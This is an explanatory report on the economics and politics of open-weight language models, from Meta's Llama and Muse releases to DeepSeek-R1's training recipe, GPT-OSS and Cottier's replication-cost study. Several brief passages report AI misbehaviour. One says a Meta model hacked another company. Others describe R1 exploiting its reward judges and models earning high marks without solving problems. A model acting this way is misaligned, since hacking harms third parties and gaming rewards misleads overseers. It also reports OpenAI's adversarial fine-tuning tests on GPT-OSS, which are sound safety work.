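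Economists have a standard explanation for why Meta releases its models openly. Two products are complements when they are useful together, and a company gains when its product's complement becomes cheap. Meta earns its money from advertising on its apps. Cheap language models help it and its users make more content and better features, and they reduce what OpenAI and Google can charge for theirs. By contrast, Fortune wrote that a developer that sells access to its models has reason to keep them private, because rivals could copy them or turn them into a cheap commodity.

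This explanation fits Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 well, including the clause about very large companies, but it fits the earlier models badly. A company trying to make AI cheap would not have forbidden commercial use of OPT-175B and LLaMA, and Meta's researchers at the time seem to have wanted much the same things as academics elsewhere. The explanation also doesn't account for why Meta paid to train its own models when it could have used cheap ones from other open developers. Zuckerberg evidently wanted influence over the standard that others built on, as well as a low price.

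If the explanation is right for the later models, however, it also implies that Meta would stop publishing its models if it began selling access to them or relying on them for its advantage over competitors, because publishing would then hurt its business.

### The return to closed models

Zuckerberg began to qualify his position in July 2025, a year after the letter. In a memo about "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people, he cited safety concerns and wrote that Meta would need to be "rigorous" in deciding what to open, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* When investors asked him about it the same day, he replied, "I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed on this", and said that Meta had always opened some models and kept others closed.

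He was right that Meta had never published everything, but it had published its leading language models since Llama 2. That changed in April 2026, when Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division formed in 2025, released its first model, Muse Spark, without the weights. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* described this as Meta's return to closed releases after the restructuring.

On 10 August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. It carries the same Apache 2.0 licence as OpenLLaMA, without LLaMA's limits on commercial use (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). Meta also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, its most powerful model at the time, "in coming weeks" (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

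Zuckerberg gave his reasons in an essay published the same day. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quoted him as saying that Meta would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". That is an organisational reason for the pause, whereas in 2025 he had spoken of safety. A company that closes a model because it is dangerous might be expected to explain why it has since become less dangerous.

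His answer on safety was mainly about procedure. Meta's independent directors would approve the criteria a model had to meet before release and could check whether a release had met them. How much this restrains Meta depends on the criteria, since the directors can only hold the company to criteria they have approved.

Zuckerberg also argued more directly than before against keeping powerful AI closed. According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, he objected to the view that AI is so dangerous that the only safe option is for a few organisations to control it. He wrote that most other laboratories were building AI for companies, governments and other institutions, so if they led, power would shift away from individuals. He had made this argument in 2024 against commercial secrecy, and he now also used it against keeping models closed out of caution.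 Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted in their headline that he published the essay days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

Meta had other reasons to return to openness that summer. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Chinese developers were leading in open-weight models and that businesses were worried about rising AI bills. Zuckerberg asked the US government to relax restrictions on training data so that American open models could compete. He also defended distillation, which helps companies catch up at the leaders' expense, while OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for help against rivals who distil their models on a large scale. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treated the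 announcement as an attempt to revive a struggling strategy.

### What Meta opened in October

Meta kept its promise on 15 October 2026, a little over nine weeks later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Models of this type route each piece of text through a small part of the network, so they need a lot of memory but relatively little calculation. Meta says the model runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The weights fit in that space only if each parameter takes up little more than a byte. Such machines cost far more than most people would spend on a computer, but BLOOM needed eight professional GPUs in 2022.

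The model Zuckerberg had promised in August was Muse Spark 1.2, according to the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta said it released the weights because everyone should be free to run advanced models, including at home, and because open weights help safety research across the field. It had given the model extra safety training because, it acknowledged, open weights bring their own risks, and it reported that the model had met the company's thresholds for release.

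Meta released the weights with detailed test results but before the full evaluation report, which it said would come "soon". If outsiders find a serious problem in that report, Meta can no longer withdraw the model. Users can also undo the extra safety training by training the model further.

The licence is stricter than Muse Glimmer's. Most developers can use the model for free, but a business with more than $20 million in revenue over the past year needs a separate agreement before it sells access to the model through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models without such a limit. Meta now offers its own API and a programming tool, Muse Code, so Zuckerberg's argument that open models cost Meta no revenue is weaker than it was in 2024, and the clause suggests that Meta knows this.

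Muse Spark Open was no longer Meta's strongest model when it was released. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta had recently launched a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, and intended to keep it proprietary. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as reasons.

| Model | Date | Who could get the weights from Meta | Main limit on use |
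|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | Approved researchers | No commercial use |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Approved researchers | No commercial use |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Anyone accepting the licence | Separate licence for the largest companies |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Anyone accepting the licence | Separate licence for the largest companies |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Nobody | Use on Meta's terms |
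| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Anyone | Very few |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Anyone accepting the licence | Agreement needed to sell API access above $20 million in revenue |
| Muse Wonder | By October 2026 | Nobody | Use on Meta's terms |

### A response that depends on one company

Unlike EleutherAI's volunteers, Meta could pay engineers, buy thousands of GPUs and train models that competed with the best closed ones. In 2023 and 2024 it did more than anyone else to put strong American models on people's own machines. But EleutherAI stopped when its goal had been met and other groups were publishing large models, whereas Meta stopped releasing open models, and later resumed, because its own circumstances changed. Nobody outside the company had a say in either decision.

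Meta's change of policy counts against the idea that closing a model reliably provokes an open response. OpenAI and Google kept withholding their best models throughout, so if their secrecy alone had driven Meta, its policy should have stayed the same. Instead, Meta published its best models while it was trying to weaken competitors who sold access, and became more selective once it had an expensive new laboratory and its own API. Its objections to concentrated power may be sincere, but they did not stop it from closing Muse Spark or Muse Wonder.

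Meta can close its next model, but it can't take back Llama 3.1 or Muse Spark Open, and developers can keep adapting the copies they have. Losing newer open models matters most to people who built on Llama expecting a better open version to follow each release. By the summer of 2026, the leading open alternatives were Chinese.

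## Chinese open-weight models and the American and European response

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 was the world's largest open-weight model. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in overall ability, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Harvey, an American company that sells software to lawyers, soon trained Kimi K3 further on legal work to make its own model, Tenet. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, had done much the same with an earlier Kimi model in March, according to Xinhua's *中 오픈웨이트 모델, 글로벌 AI 핵심 기술로 부상* (2026).

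Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, presented these models as a challenge to the "closed" path of Western companies, which it accused of creating an oligopoly. On that view, Chinese developers publish their models because American developers do not, much as EleutherAI did. The Chinese developers' own explanations only partly fit this view.

### Liang Wenfeng's reasons

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In May 2024, DeepSeek set off a price war in China with V2, a model it offered at about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. That July, six months before DeepSeek became famous, Liang told a Chinese business publication why the company gave its models away. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an annotated translation of the interview.

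When the interviewer asked how DeepSeek would protect itself if it published its inventions, Liang answered that closed source gives a company only "temporary" protection and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He expected DeepSeek's lasting advantage to be its staff and the know-how they gain from their work. He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and that engineers take pride in seeing others follow them. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and thought the respect it earned made DeepSeek attractive to work for.

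Later in the interview, Liang said that technology has no secrets but that "replication requires time and cost", which made Nvidia's lead safer than it looked. This is in some tension with his earlier answer, because secrecy gives a company at least as much time as rivals need to copy its invention. Liang could give up that advantage because DeepSeek did not depend on income from its models and he wanted other companies to build products on them. A company that depended on selling access to its models would have had more to lose.

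Liang objected that Chinese companies had spent thirty years applying other people's inventions and contributed few of their own, not that he lacked access to GPT-4's weights. His interviewer pointed out that most Chinese developers copied the architecture of Meta's Llama, which Liang considered two generations behind the best. He estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing as the world's leaders for the same result, because they lagged twofold in model design and training and twofold again in their use of data. DeepSeek was therefore trying to improve on an open American model as well as catch up with closed ones. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile, adds that he had adopted an open-source culture that American technologists used to praise as their own.

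Safety played little part in Liang's reasoning. ChinaTalk noted that DeepSeek's mission statement did not mention safety. Minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and his investors leaked in July 2026, and according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, the dangers of very capable AI never came up. Liang was not arguing against anyone's caution, so his case is weak evidence that caution provokes replication.

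By the time of the leak, DeepSeek had taken outside money for the first time. It raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang, according to Sinocism (2026). He told investors that business customers were the company's biggest source of revenue. ChinaTalk inferred that these customers pay for the API, since DeepSeek's licence lets anyone run the models on their own machines for free. In February 2025 DeepSeek had calculated that a day's use of its API could bring in $562,027, more than six times what the computing cost. The calculation assumed that everyone paid full price, which many did not, but it shows how a company can give away a model and still earn money by running it well.

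*DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, a blogger's account of the leaked recording based on a machine translation, quotes Liang as saying that openness and low prices give the organisation "cohesion". When DeepSeek cut the price of one model by three-quarters, people cheered in the company chat. The blogger doubts that this is all idealism, because a company that cannot buy enough chips gives up less than it seems to when it forgoes profit, and talk of modest margins also reassures investors. The Low Down warns in its own translation that Liang has not confirmed the recording. But he had already promised in 2024, when DeepSeek had no outside investors to please, that it would not turn to closed source, and it has published all its models since R1 under a permissive licence.

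### Cloud customers, chips and the state

Other Chinese developers have plainer commercial reasons for publishing their models. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that he wanted its Qwen models to become the Android of the AI era. Google gives Android away and earns money from how people use it. In January 2026 Alibaba Cloud published parts of a state television discussion that dwelt on foreign customers. One was Airbnb, whose chief executive had said his business relied heavily on a Chinese model, according to Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen. The economic explanation for Llama 2, that Meta gained from cheap models, fits Alibaba even better, because Alibaba sells the computing that an open model needs. It also fits Xiaomi, which publishes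 its MiMo models and earns its money from phones, cars and household devices.

Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) talk more about reputation and principle. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, says that developers around the world now measure their work against Chinese open models and that foreign institutions study them, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, says developers should open the most advanced capabilities as widely as possible so that anyone can use them. But at a Beijing summit in early 2026, shortly after Zhipu's stock market listing, Tang was the first to caution against the industry's enthusiasm for open models, according to Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

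Laboratories also have a research motive for releasing open models. In AI Proem's *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping*, Tiezhen Wang, who worked with Asian laboratories for Hugging Face, describes open source as a way to coordinate research as well as distribute models. A laboratory with few chips has particular reason to value this, since outsiders run experiments on its models that it lacks the computing power to run itself.

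Chip scarcity also encourages openness more directly. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, pointed out that publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines, so it could spread far beyond what Moonshot could host. The shortage cannot be the whole reason, because Moonshot had published the weights of earlier models. But American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, do give Chinese companies a reason to publish that is unrelated to OpenAI's secrecy.

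In June 2024 OpenAI told users in China, many of whom reached its API through intermediaries, that it would block their traffic from 9 July. Alibaba, Zhipu and Baidu immediately offered these customers free use of their own services. The block clearly created demand for substitutes, but it came too late to explain why the substitutes had open weights. Alibaba had published its first open-weight Qwen models in August 2023, and DeepSeek had published its first models that November. The customers wanted a working API, which a closed Chinese model could also have provided.

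State policy also came after the first releases. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China noted in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that President Xi Jinping repeated China's commitment to open-source AI at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. The government can present openness as patriotic and put pressure on companies that change course. Its money has been less important for DeepSeek, which raised 50 billion yuan, 1 billion of it from the national AI investment fund. The state appears to have adopted a strategy that companies had already chosen for their own reasons, and its support may matter most when those reasons weaken.

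Chinese companies' incentives to publish weights may already be weakening. Schaefer described speculation that these companies could not afford to publish for much longer, because bigger models cost more to train and a closed model makes it easier to earn the money back. Moonshot took a halfway position with its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was available only through its own service from 23 October 2026 until it published the weights on 4 November. Ordinary users face few limits, but very large operators must reach an agreement with Moonshot. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) cites a threshold of $20 million in annual revenue, the same figure that Meta set for Muse Spark Open. Moonshot can therefore let others run the model and still ask the largest operators for payment.

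Two rivals also limited their releases that week. Tencent presented Hy4, a 770-billion-parameter model, and promised to publish the weights but gave no date. Baidu published only the base version of ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which it had not yet trained for conversation. Describing its safety work, Tencent said it had filtered its training data to remove material that teaches hacking, and reported that Hy4 scored 30.4 out of 100 on a test of designing biology experiments, well below the leading models. These are Tencent's own results, but they show that at least one Chinese developer now tests for misuse risks before publishing a model.

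Chip supply could slow the releases further. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed its schedule because it had lost access to advanced processors. The US government had tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing to Chinese companies. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. American restrictions can make Chinese companies more willing to share their models, but they can also make new models harder to train.

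### What DeepSeek-R1 rebuilt

DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case of an open-weight developer working out a method that a closed developer had withheld. DeepSeek published it on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI presented o1. OpenAI had said that it used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make o1 reason in text before answering, but it did not say what it rewarded, what problems it used or how it prepared the model. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* called the recipe "a well kept secret" until DeepSeek's release.

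DeepSeek's researchers began with an experiment called R1-Zero (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). They used DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Developers would normally train such a model next on human-written examples. The researchers skipped this step because they suspected that human examples would limit how the model reasoned.

The researchers instead gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic that a computer could mark. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program rewarded each answer for being correct and for placing the reasoning in a marked section before the result. The researchers then scored each answer relative to the group using the formula Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r), where rᵢ is the reward for answer i and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16. If four answers are correct and earn one point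 each, while the other twelve earn none, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

Training then adjusted the weights to make answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. Two limits kept the process stable. One capped how much any single step could gain from changing the probability of an answer, and the other penalised the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for the separate network that an older method used to estimate how good each answer should have been. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the useful problems are those it solves sometimes but not always.

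The researchers repeated this for 10,400 steps with 32 problems in each. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, the competition exam OpenAI had used to present o1, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. OpenAI had reported 74% for o1 with single attempts. When R1-Zero answered each question 16 times and the researchers took the most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Its answers also grew longer during training and began to include checks and fresh attempts, although nobody had shown it how. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in its reasoning.

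DeepSeek also reported that it did not use a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model under heavy training tends to find ways of earning a high mark without solving the problem. Outsiders had speculated that o1 depended on such judges, or on an elaborate search through possible steps. R1-Zero reached results similar to o1's in mathematics by using automatic marking of final answers instead.

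R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within one answer. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the model's scores. Next, DeepSeek had the model generate many answers, kept the good ones and trained on them together with ordinary writing and conversation, about 800,000 samples in total according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A second round of reinforcement learning used two neural networks as judges, one for helpfulness and one for safety. DeepSeek included general requests only in the last 400 of this round's 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit the judges when trained with them for too long.

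DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, a paper, and several smaller models made by training Qwen and Llama on R1's answers. Its licence allowed others to train on R1's answers too. OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, but four months later users could read R1's full reasoning, so anyone could collect comparable material as training data.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether o1 was trained in the same way as DeepSeek's R1. Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote shortly after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen had no interest in flattering a rival, so his statement is good evidence, but it leaves open how much DeepSeek missed. OpenAI has also suggested that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, which would make the work less independent than it looked.

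DeepSeek would very likely have released a reasoning model even if OpenAI had published o1's recipe, which would mainly have saved it time. In a 2024 interview, two months before o1 appeared, Liang named mathematics and code as one of DeepSeek's three main bets. He compared them to the board game Go, in which a system can check its own results and teach itself to a high level. R1-Zero is based on a similar idea. OpenAI's demonstration that such training worked probably encouraged DeepSeek to put more effort into it, but DeepSeek was already pursuing the idea and publishing its models.

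### What Open-R1 had to reconstruct

Within days of R1's release, engineers at Hugging Face started Open-R1, a project to rebuild the parts DeepSeek had kept private. TechCrunch's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version* (2025) quoted one of them, Elie Bakouch, complaining that there was "no open dataset, experiment details, or intermediate models available". Anyone could run or modify R1, but nobody could retrace how DeepSeek had made it. Without the training code, outsiders did not know which settings worked or how they would change with model size.

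SourcePulse's *open-r1 by huggingface* summarises the three stages the engineers planned. They would first use R1's published weights to generate a large collection of reasoning examples and train smaller models on it, as DeepSeek had done. They would then repeat the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, which would probably require new sets of problems in mathematics, logic and programming. Finally, they would take a base model through the whole sequence. Some readers objected that the project could not call itself a reproduction before it had results. One of the engineers replied that their post was an introduction and that they were not claiming to have reproduced R1 yet.

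R1's weights helped Hugging Face most with the first stage, which it completed in May 2025 by publishing 350,000 reasoning samples that it had generated with R1 and checked. The other two stages require finding good problems, tuning the rewards and paying for many training runs, and the weights help much less with those. Hugging Face still describes the repository as a work in progress.

DeepSeek filled some of the gaps. Its revised paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, gives the learning rates, the number of problems at each step and the length of each training stage, but these details do not replace the data. A laboratory that wanted R1's abilities could download R1, so Open-R1 drew people who wanted to understand or improve the method. Like the makers of RedPajama, they were not trying to get around a safety precaution.

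### OpenAI's return to open weights

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, someone asked Sam Altman in a public question session on Reddit whether OpenAI would publish model weights. Altman replied that the company was discussing it. He said he personally thought OpenAI had "been on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and that this was not its highest priority (quoted in full in Willison 2025).

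Within two months, OpenAI announced that it would release an open-weight model. DeepSeek seemed an obvious cause, and industry insiders described two others to Fortune (2025). Business customers wanted models that they could inspect and adapt, and OpenAI found it harder to justify staying entirely closed as its lead shrank. These causes are connected, because customers could press harder for open models once DeepSeek had shown that one could come close to OpenAI's best.

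Altman postponed the release twice during the summer, the second time for more safety tests. The two GPT-OSS models, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, appeared on 5 August 2025. The smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. They were OpenAI's first open language models since GPT-2, as the researcher Nathan Lambert noted in his newsletter, Interconnects. OpenAI published them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but kept the training data private. Users can see the models' raw reasoning, which they could not do with o1.

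Before releasing GPT-OSS, OpenAI tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make it, a kind of test it had recommended to the US government in 2024. Its researchers trained the larger GPT-OSS model further on biology and hacking tasks. The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company did not rate as highly dangerous in either field. The researchers also compared it with open models that were already available, several of them Chinese, and found that it added little to the risk.

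OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 partly because no equivalent existed. By 2025 other developers had published models so capable that another release seemed to change little, and OpenAI cited these models to justify releasing GPT-OSS. Each open release can make the next easier to justify, even if no developer publishes anything it considers dangerous. OpenAI still kept its best models private, launching GPT-5 two days after GPT-OSS without releasing the weights.

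### American programmes with different opponents

American policy on open weights had already moved away from restriction. In July 2024 the NTIA, the agency that had received OpenAI's comments, concluded that the evidence did not justify limiting the publication of weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan argued that open models let start-ups avoid depending on one supplier and let companies keep sensitive data from vendors. It also argued that open models could become global standards and that America should supply them. The plan left developers to choose between open and closed release. It proposed giving researchers better access to computing and helping small businesses adopt open models, and it told government testers to check Chinese models for censorship and propaganda.

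The arguments over GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not involved DeepSeek or China. By the Action Plan's reasoning, an American developer that keeps its weights private may be leaving the market to a Chinese one. The plan treats American open models as the remedy for Chinese open models, and that argument does not depend on OpenAI or Anthropic having been wrong to close their models.

Lambert made the same case in more detail. In the summer of 2025 he called for an "American DeepSeek Project", which he soon renamed the ATOM Project, for American Truly Open Models. In his launch post on Interconnects, *Towards American Truly Open Models*, he warned that the United States was losing its relevance in open models to China. The ATOM Project said that at least five Chinese laboratories were publishing models that matched or beat the best American open model. It recommended that the country maintain several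 laboratories devoted to open models, each with at least 10,000 of the most advanced GPUs, about ten times as many as Meta used for OPT-175B.

ATOM collects signatures and measures which open models people use, but it does not train models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open models to show whose work other people build on. ATOM objects that the leading open models are Chinese, so American companies could satisfy it without publishing their strongest systems, as long as the models they did publish beat the Chinese ones.

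The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit that employed Lambert when he started ATOM, had an aim that predated the project. It released its first Olmo model in February 2024, almost a year before R1. Willison pointed out that Olmo 3, from November 2025, came with its full training data, a record of the training process and partly trained copies, unlike most open-weight models. *Ai2 and fully Open AI models* reports that Ai2 also publishes Tulu, a guide to the later stages of training, with its data and code. These releases counter the secrecy of both closed American companies and DeepSeek, which, like OpenAI, doesn't let outsiders examine its training data. In that respect Ai2 continues EleutherAI's work. Its funding owes something to the newer rivalry, because in August 2025, three weeks after the Action Plan appeared, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million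 for open models to support American science.

Nvidia also publishes a family of models called Nemotron. It began releasing the third generation in December 2025, including the weights and much of the training data, and added a larger version in March 2026. Nvidia sells chips to both closed and open developers, so it has little reason to oppose either. Open models can still benefit it, because thousands of companies running them on their own machines make a broader market than a few giant customers, and Nvidia gains if those models suit its hardware. DeepSeek's move to Huawei's chips makes it more urgent for Nvidia that they do.

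By late 2026 Meta had returned with Muse Spark Open, and Amazon had published an open-weight model called Ergo. American companies, including Cursor and Harvey, also kept building on Chinese weights. Which weights American companies build on is a better measure of the Action Plan's progress than the number of American releases. O'Brien (2026) reported in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* that Kimi K3 had surprised the American industry, a year and a half after R1 did.

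| Programme | What it publishes | What it mainly responds to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | Weights | DeepSeek's success and customers who want to run models themselves |
| ATOM Project | Measurements and recommendations | Chinese leadership in open models |
| Olmo (Ai2) | Weights, data, code and partly trained copies | Secrecy about training, in closed and open-weight models |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | Weights and much of the data | Demand for its chips |
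| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | Weights | European customers' wish for independence |
| Apertus (Swiss public institutions) | Weights, data-preparation code and partly trained copies | Closed training and poor coverage of smaller languages |

### Europe

Mistral, a French company that former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in 2023, made its name with small models that anyone could download. In February 2024 it released a stronger model, Mistral Large, only through an API. That July an interviewer cited Mistral and OpenAI as companies that had gone from open to closed and asked Liang whether DeepSeek would do the same. Mistral has since partly returned to open releases, and in December 2025 it published the weights of the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence. It sells itself to European governments and businesses as a supplier whose models they can run themselves,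 and there it competes with Chinese models that are also free to download.

Apertus is closer to BLOOM. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its makers trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the data not in English. They left out pages whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect them, even if copies had been made before the request, and published the code needed to rebuild the dataset. They wanted a model that a public body could inspect and legally defend, rather than one that matched the strongest closed models, and would have had that reason whether or not OpenAI had published its weights.

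The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, has an exemption for open models. Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free licence do not have to provide some of the documentation that others must give to regulators and to companies building on the model. They must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about thirty times GPT-3's total. The European Commission has also said that a licence does not count as free if it restricts commercial use or limits the number of users. Llama's licence does not qualify because of its clause about companies with more than 700 million users. The exemption is therefore least likely to cover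 the largest open models, whose developers most need to recover their costs.

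## What a replication needs and what withholding removes

Replicating a closed language model takes six things: the knowledge that the approach works, a method, training code, data, compute and skilled people. A developer that keeps its weights private makes some of these harder for others to get but doesn't affect the rest. Meta and Alibaba can decide for themselves whether to build an open counterpart to a closed model, while EleutherAI had to wait for someone to lend it GPUs and BigScience needed a government grant.

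The main historical evidence on this comes from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote in 2022 as a fellow at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He examined GPT-3 and eight similar models and consulted about 30 experts. The figures are his own estimates. For most of them he gave a range that he thought 90% likely to contain the true value, and the top of the range is often ten times the bottom. He warned that he was generalising from a few cases in one field, and that many of his conclusions rested more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

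### The six inputs

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up other developers, ahead of donated compute and free training software. Cottier ranked compute as the main obstacle, followed by expertise.

Publicity mattered because the richest developers, such as Google and DeepMind, already had the engineers, data and computers to train a model like GPT-3 when OpenAI published its paper. In Cottier's view, they had not yet grasped how useful such a model would be or how predictably models improve with size. He estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, another developer would have needed about six months to discover either. His estimate is hard to check. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, told him that the company had begun enlarging its models before GPT-3, which then added "an organizational push".

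Withholding a model's weights does not stop others from learning that it is worth building. Excitement about GPT-3 took off only when people with API access began posting demonstrations on Twitter. OpenAI had chosen the API partly as a precaution, but it also did the most to interest others in building such a model.

The method was mostly public too. Every developer in Cottier's case studies published its model's design and training settings. Developers usually find good settings by training many small models and looking for a pattern, so published settings save a replicating team some of that work. Cottier put the average saving at 8% of the compute needed to replicate GPT-3. The saving can be much larger for a team that would otherwise guess badly and waste its whole training run, as Leahy did with GPT-2.

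OpenAI kept its training code and dataset private, and Cottier estimated how much this slowed the two groups trying to replicate GPT-3.

| What OpenAI did | Estimated effect | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Published the papers on GPT-3 and scaling | Let others start about 6 months sooner | 1 to 18 months |
| Published the settings | Saved 8% of a replication's compute | 1% to 20% |
| Withheld the training code | Delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
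| Withheld the training code | Delayed OPT-175B by 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Withheld the data and the code to process it | Delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

Missing code delayed replications only briefly, partly because Nvidia had published Megatron-LM, a free program for training a model across many GPUs. EleutherAI, Meta, BigScience and AI21 Labs all used it. Nvidia had commercial reasons to publish it regardless of what OpenAI did.

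Cottier estimated that collecting raw text like GPT-3's cost $660,000, about a thirtieth of what a typical project spent on computing. But his estimates measure delay and provide little information about data quality, which BigScience suspected had limited the performance of one of its test models.

Of the things a replication needs, withholding the weights protects compute best, because anyone without them must pay for the training again or wait for cheaper chips. Cottier put the cost of compute for GPT-3's final training run at $12 million (range $5 million to $33 million) and for OPT-175B's, two years later, at $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million). Most of the fall came from hardware. Meta trained OPT-175B on Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI had used and cost about the same to rent. Cottier's totals, including failed runs and preliminary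 experiments, were $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B.

Using a finished model costs far less than replicating one. Cottier estimates that generating 150 million English words in a day with BLOOM would cost about $240 in computing, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API. One excellent computer science graduate could set this up in about three months.

Skill and money can partly replace each other. Cottier thought that only the best three to seven laboratories could replicate GPT-3 on a compute budget of about $2 million, because that budget leaves almost no room for failed runs, but that about four people with two years of experience between them could do it with $10 million. Withholding weights slows the spread of skill a little, since outsiders can't study the model directly, but it can't keep skilled people from leaving, as several of the people who built GPT-3 did when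 they left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

Cottier later came to doubt one of his main comparisons, writing in online comments on the study that he would probably no longer class OPT-175B as a successful replication because evidence had emerged that it was worse than GPT-3. If so, the $1.7 million paid for a weaker model, and matching GPT-3 would have cost more. He also wrote that GPT-3 had spread more slowly than GPT-2 because it needed about a hundred times as much compute and OpenAI had released only an API, with no smaller versions of the model.

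### Four ways to announce a model

A developer with a new model can publish a paper and the weights, publish the paper alone, sell a product without explaining how it works, or say nothing.

DeepSeek published a paper and the weights for R1, so nobody who wanted to use the model had to pay to train it again.

OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but withheld the weights. The paper gave Google and DeepMind the one thing Cottier thought they lacked. EleutherAI could read the same paper but lacked the computing power, and its largest model had 20 billion parameters.

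OpenAI sold o1 as a product but described its training only in outline, so rivals learned where to put their effort but not how to do the work. DeepSeek, which was already pursuing similar ideas, matched o1's mathematics scores about four months later. The case shows how short a lead a secret method can give over a well-prepared rival, but it is weaker evidence of how long an unprepared rival would need.

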